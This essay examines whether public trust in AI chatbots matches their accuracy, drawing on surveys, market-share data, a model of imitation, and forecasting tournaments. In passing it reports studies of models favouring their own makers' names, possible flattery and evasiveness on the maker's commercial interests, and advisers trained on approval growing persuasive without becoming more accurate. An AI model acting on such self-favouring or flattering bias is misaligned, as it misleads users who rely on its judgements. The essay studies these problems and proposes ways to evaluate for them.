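No single test can therefore show whether trust matches reliability. Researchers would need to take a representative sample of the questions people ask, sort them by kind, and measure how often each product answers each kind correctly. They would also need to ask the same people how often they expect the product to be right on each kind, and repeat all of this after major updates. Polls that ask whether people trust AI "somewhat" cannot replace this, because someone who expects 70% accuracy and someone who expects 95% may both choose that answer.

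### How often people open the sources

Users can sometimes check an answer by opening the pages it links to. The Digital News Report found that only 4% of people always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports this 4% alongside the 44% of users who trust AI news, which makes it sound as if hardly any users check.

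But the 4% is a share of all respondents in 27 countries, only 9% of whom used chatbots for news. Allowing for rounding, this suggests that between 37% and 53% of people who use chatbots for news say they click through regularly. Those who do are more likely than search engine users to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source, and less likely to be looking for more detail.

People probably overstate how often they click the links in AI search answers. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, a third of those who had seen such answers said they always or often did. When the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025, they clicked a link in the AI summary on about 1% of the pages that had a summary. If a third of people had clicked a link even half of the time, the figure would have been at least 16%. The Reuters Institute considers its result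 broadly in line with web-tracking data, a view that is hard to reconcile with Pew's figure.

People who trusted AI search answers also said they clicked links more often than people who distrusted them, by 46% to 20%. They may be reading more about something they already believe. Or they may have come to trust the answers because the sources they opened supported those answers, in which case clicking gives them some feedback on the adviser. But at the rate Pew recorded, someone who reads ten AI summaries a day would open only about three sources a month. Even if one summary in ten were wrong, and the source always revealed it, they would discover a mistake this way only about once every three months.

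## Could early trust become fixed, and what would keep it responsive?

Someone who discovers a chatbot's mistake only once every few months has little reason to look for a better chatbot. If this is true of most users, the first adviser to win their trust might keep it, however good its rivals become. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls this trust lock-in, in which early, undeserved trust in a tool sustains itself and better tools cannot displace it. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might cope with rapid progress in AI.

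### How trust could sustain itself

Forethought describes a loop in which people adopt tools they trust, and widely adopted tools gain more trust. It considers this normally fine, but harmful if the early winner is a bad tool. The tool's maker might have an agenda and present the tool as neutral. Forethought thinks it may be more likely that a mediocre product arrives before the good ones.

Surveys suggest that trust leads people to use chatbots, and they give weaker support to the idea that widespread use leads people to trust them. Recent AI users surveyed by YouGov saw ChatGPT and Gemini, the two most popular tools, as the most accurate, according to EMARKETER's *Consumers' preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT's lead*. Those users may have noticed that the tools were accurate, or they may have assumed it because so many people used them. But if most people chose ChatGPT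 because others had, its popularity is weak evidence of its accuracy, like agreement among Goldman's experts who repeat one another.

Forethought adds that commercial incentives could produce tools that praise themselves and disparage their rivals. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that models favour their own names. They gave each model two names, such as "GPT" and "Gemini", and a list of good and bad words, then told it to write one of the names after each word. When used through their companies' public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude paired 87% to 98% of the words with names in their own favour.

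The preference depended on the model being told which model it was. When the researchers used GPT-4o through its programming interface, without the company's usual instructions, it showed no preference. When they told it that it was Gemini, it favoured Gemini. Such a bias would pass to each new model automatically, because the company's instructions include the product's name. Matching words is very different from steering a user towards a worse product, but Lehr and colleagues also found self-preference when models evaluated proposals for AI technologies.

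How much harm this does may depend on what other information the model has. In the experiments in *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), language models recommending products chose well-known brands almost every time when the products were otherwise identical, but this advantage disappeared when the products differed at all in quality. If the same is true when people ask a chatbot which chatbot to use, a published difference in accuracy could outweigh a familiar name.

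Better tools can also gain users if people recognise them as better, but people may not. Lukas Finnveden argues in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) that those who are bad at judging what is true will also struggle to judge which methods are good at finding it. A good or bad start can therefore perpetuate itself.

An extreme case shows how this could happen. Adviser A is right on 85% of yes-or-no questions and adviser B on 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated. A user who trusts A asks it to mark B's answers, and A marks every answer that differs from its own as wrong. The two agree on about 82% of questions, so that is B's mark. Even if B were never wrong, its mark would rise only to 85%. To score any higher, it would have to make some of the same mistakes as A.

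Real chatbots are less rigid, since many can look things up before they grade an answer. Finnveden also thinks people often choose the truth when they can see the choice clearly. He considers this argument less solid than the case that AI's effect on people's beliefs will matter.

### A model of imitation

The economist Brian Arthur showed in the 1980s that when a technology becomes more attractive the more people use it, small accidents early on can decide which of two technologies wins, and the winner may be the worse one. A simple model in the same spirit shows what this would take for AI advisers. Adviser A starts with 80% of users and B with 20%. Newcomers choose A with probability

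sᵏ × a / (sᵏ × a + (1 − s)ᵏ × b),

where s is A's share of users, a and b are the accuracies of A and B, and k is the strength of imitation.

A newcomer who asks one acquaintance which adviser to use imitates with a strength of about k = 1. One who asks two acquaintances, and keeps asking new pairs until both give the same answer, imitates with a strength of about k = 2. At k = 1, A wins 78% of newcomers, slightly less than its existing share, so it slowly loses ground. At k = 2 it wins 93% and pulls away:

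| Number of users | A's share if k = 1 | A's share if k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 80% | 80% |
| Twice as many | 79% | 88% |
| Ten times as many | 75% | 97% |

With these numbers, A gains users whenever k is above about 1.08, so a mild preference for the more popular adviser is enough. At k = 2, B would need about 47% of users before it began to gain more, even though it is ten points more accurate.

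The model arguably understates B's advantage, since B makes only a third as many mistakes as A. If newcomers choose by how rarely each adviser is wrong, A attracts only 57% of them at k = 1. At k = 2, it still attracts 84%, enough to increase its overall share.

A minority who compare the advisers for themselves can change the result. Someone who puts 20 questions to each adviser and checks the answers will see B make fewer mistakes than A about 79% of the time and more about 8% of the time. If they choose at random when the two tie, they will pick B about 85% of the time. If one newcomer in six did this while the rest imitated at k = 2, A would win about 80% of newcomers and its share would almost stop growing.

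Nobody seems to have measured k for chatbots. People in the model also choose only once, a limitation that matters more as fewer newcomers remain. Half of American adults already use chatbots, so A's position would depend increasingly on whether its existing users leave.

### How often people switch

So far the most popular chatbot has been losing market share. *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the data company Apptopia showing that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January 2026. Gemini's share rose from 14.7% to 25.2%, and that of xAI's Grok from 1.6% to 15.2%. At k = 1, A loses only five points even after a tenfold increase in users, whereas ChatGPT lost 24 points in a year, so imitation can't have been the main force in this market.

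Accuracy may not have been the main cause either. In *State of AI 2026*, a summary of data from the research company Sensor Tower, Huang (2026) attributes Gemini's growth partly to its place in Android phones and other Google services. Nolan mentions a new model, but also a viral image generator. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* concludes that people often use their phone's default assistant.

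In March 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the US Department of War, Americans removed the ChatGPT app at up to about three times the usual rate. Many of them appeared to switch to Claude, whose maker, Anthropic, had declined to work with the Pentagon, and for five days Claude had more downloads than ChatGPT. Users could evidently leave easily, and news coverage could prompt them to do so. But the news was about OpenAI's conduct and gave users no reason to think that ChatGPT's answers had become less accurate.

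Falling market share is thus good evidence against lock-in, but poor evidence that trust follows reliability. The market also remains concentrated. According to Huang, ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek account for nearly 90% of the time people spend in AI assistant apps.

Many people use more than one chatbot, though estimates vary widely. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, found that 82% of active users had used at least two in the past six months, and that the average was 2.8. They recruited mostly through technology forums, so their respondents were unusually keen users. Apptopia puts the share at one in five, but counts only apps. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), the shares of adults who use each of seven chatbots add up to 116%, while only 49% use any chatbot. Those shares are possible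 only if more than a third of chatbot users use at least two.

Using two chatbots helps only if people compare their answers. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that many people switch between chatbots depending on the task, which gives them little chance to see both answer the same question. Some people interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) did cross-check. One pasted ChatGPT's answer into Gemini, asked for supporting evidence, and then asked ChatGPT whether that evidence was correct.

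Cross-checking can reveal many errors. If A and B make unrelated mistakes on yes-or-no questions, they disagree on about 18 in 100, and when they agree they are right 99% of the time. But the disagreements do not show which adviser is worse, and real chatbots will share some mistakes.

Other interviewees stayed with one model because it already had information about them. One wanted to keep using Gemini for questions about hobbies because "Gemini knows I'm crazy about birds" and another model would start without that information. The more a chatbot stores about its users, the more they lose by leaving it, so switching may not remain as easy as in 2026. Some interviewees also blamed poor answers on their own wording instead of on the model.

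Awan and colleagues found that people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who had used a competitor first. They attribute the gap to habit and defaults. The second group may also be harder to please because they can compare ChatGPT with another tool.

Programmers and companies that build on AI models have more reason to compare them. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that such users adopted new models quickly and that popular apps used several models at once. But when a new version of Claude Sonnet came out, it mainly replaced earlier versions of Claude Sonnet, which suggests that even these users often stay with a name they know.

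In another essay, Forethought concedes that self-reinforcing loops do not go on forever. People who notice that their sources are getting worse lose trust in them and find new ways to check. Misleading a population has always taken many willing helpers, and greater distortion provokes more opposition. Outside sources, such as other countries' media or plain experience, also limit how wrong people can become. Forethought worries that AI weakens these limits, because automated labour removes the need for willing helpers and because people and institutions adapt more slowly than AI changes what they read.

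The switching figures suggest that in 2026 users could still react fairly quickly. But most of them lacked a good reason to prefer one adviser's answers to another's.

### What independent evaluators could measure

An evaluator can supply that reason far more easily than users can. An evaluator needs to ask each adviser about 140 questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one that is right 85% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing 50 kinds of question separately would take about 7,000 questions per adviser, which is too many for any user but not for an organisation.

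Finnveden proposes that independent evaluators publish reports on how truthful AI systems are. The reports would give the share of statements that are clearly true, debatable or clearly false. They would also show whether a system contradicts itself when talking to different audiences or becomes evasive on questions that involve its maker's commercial interests. In a further test, researchers would let people talk to the adviser about a subject and then see whether they answered related questions better or worse than before. An adviser that made no false statements could still fail this test by leaving out what its users most needed to know.

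Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes "flip tests" for bias. An evaluator asks an adviser to judge the same conduct twice, changing only which company did it. If the adviser consistently judges its own maker more leniently, the difference between its verdicts measures the bias. The same method can detect flattery if the evaluator changes only the opinion the user seems to hold.

Forethought expects that most people will never look at such results. It aims them at journalists and other influential people, and at developers, who tend to improve what they can measure. A small readership might be enough. In the model, one newcomer in six had to check 40 answers by hand, but a newcomer who reads a reliable ranking can skip this checking, as most Wikipedia readers do.

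Scores can become a poor measure of reliability once companies train their models to do well on the test. *Design Sketches* suggests changing the methods from time to time, though this makes it harder to compare scores across years. Evaluators also need funding, and if it comes from AI companies, they will face the same temptation as the rating agencies to favour the clients who pay them. Forethought suggests leaving evaluation to organisations that have less money but better incentives, since evaluating an adviser may cost less than building a rival one.

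An evaluator with thousands of answers to mark will probably use AI to do it. If the AI marker makes the same mistakes as one of the advisers, it will mark those mistakes as correct and give that adviser too high a score. Human specialists can re-mark a random sample to see how often this happens, but only where they know the answer.

### A public record of forecasts

Forecasts are easier to score, because the outcomes eventually become known. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has been comparing AI systems with professional human forecasters since 2024. In the first tournament of 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals forecast 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots could not copy them.

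Metaculus combined the forecasts of the professionals into one team forecast and did the same for ten leading bots. It picked the bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the 99 could not earn a bot its place. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is in essence

100 × ln(p_b / p_h),

where p_b and p_h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what actually happened. If the professionals said 80% and the bots 60%, the bots score −29 if the event happens and +69 if it does not. The average for each season was:

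| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
| --- | --- |
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the eventual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026 the difference was about 0.25%, which could easily be due to chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result from a separate set of questions. Anyone who decided in mid-2025 that AI forecasts were clearly worse, and did not check again, was badly out of date within a year.

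The record is good by the standards of this subject. Metaculus publishes both defeats and near-ties, and repeats the comparison with new questions. Someone deciding whether to hire human forecasters can use the record directly. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that a human team costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

It is also noisy. During the first four seasons the bots seemed to be getting worse, but Metaculus points out that their true level might not have changed. In spring 2026 the margin of error was about 3.6 points either way. Reducing it to one point would take about 1,300 shared questions, or 13 seasons like that one. At three seasons a year, this would take more than four years, and the bots would have changed many times by then.

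The result applies to the best bots, many of which search the news and combine several models. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 and that four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. A person who reads that AI has caught up with the professionals, and then asks an ordinary chatbot about house prices, may be relying on a different product's record.

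*Design Sketches* proposes extending track records to anyone who makes public claims. Software would collect a person's or organisation's past statements, sort them into facts, predictions and promises, and score each kind separately. Forethought estimates that this would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person, which is affordable if many readers share the result. Vague statements are hard to score, and people can delete old statements or avoid making risky ones. Sources with bad scores may sue or persuade their followers that the scorer is biased. An AI adviser's record would also have to start again with each new model.

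### Questions that nobody can mark

Metaculus can score its questions because it wrote them to have clear answers, which many questions people ask AI advisers lack. A conditional forecast is a mild case, such as Alexander's example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats win, the effect can't be observed, because nobody will see what the market would have done had they lost. Someone who asks whether to leave a job has the same problem, because they will live through only one of the two careers.

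Other questions are answered too late to help people decide whether to trust an adviser. A forecast for 2050, for example, cannot be checked in 2026. Forethought suggests training models only on text from before a certain date. A model trained only on text written up to 2010 could forecast 2025, and researchers could score the forecast immediately. This would test a method of forecasting over fifteen years, but not the adviser people use, because its training text covers events up to last year.

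The hardest questions are conceptual, such as whether an argument about justice is sound or whether a computer program could be conscious. Forethought points out that people are poor at judging, in the moment, whether an explanation has clarified something or merely satisfied them. If companies train an adviser on users' approval, it may become more persuasive without being right more often, and its ratings will still rise. A good record in another field, such as forecasting elections, is little evidence that an adviser is reliable on philosophy, and a user who trusts it equally on both fails the test of discrimination.

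### Auditors, and verifiers from rival camps

When nobody can check whether an adviser's answers are right, people can still examine how it produced them. Forethought wants outsiders to be able to inspect AI tools' internal processes as well as measure their behaviour, so that an audit trail can settle disputes about which tools deserve trust. An audit might show which sources an adviser used, what instructions its maker gave it, and whether an advertiser paid for a recommendation. Researchers, journalists, regulators and rival companies would act on the findings.

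Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, likewise want technical systems that record where information comes from. They would base trust on properties others can verify, including demonstrated competence and falsifiability. They all work for Google, which has an interest in what counts as a trustworthy adviser.

An audit can catch a hidden instruction more easily than an unintended error. Even if a company publishes everything about its AI adviser, the adviser may be wrong for reasons nobody can find among the model's billions of parameters. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep instructions and training data secret, and an audit trail protects people only if someone reads it.

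People must also trust whoever does the checking, which is difficult when trust divides by party, as American trust in medicine did after 2020. Finnveden proposes that institutions with different political affiliations verify the same AI system, so that as many people as possible have a technically competent verifier they trust. Alternatively, each camp could train its own truth-seeking AI, and everyone could see whether the systems tended to agree. Ordinary voters would only need to learn what their own side's experts had concluded, without following the technical work.

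Goldman's ratio shows why approval from a hostile verifier is such strong evidence. A friendly verifier might approve 95% of sound advisers and 80% of unsound ones. Its approval would raise a person's confidence that an adviser is sound from 50% to only 54%. A hostile verifier might approve 60% of sound advisers and 10% of unsound ones, and its approval would raise that confidence from 50% to 86%.

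Verifiers might give their own camps the verdicts those camps want, because a verifier that approves an adviser its supporters dislike could lose them to a less scrupulous competitor. Agreement between the camps' own AI systems would also be weaker evidence if they had all learned from the same text. Finnveden sees an advantage in starting early, because until the results are known, each camp can expect a fair test to support what it already believes and so has less reason to oppose one.
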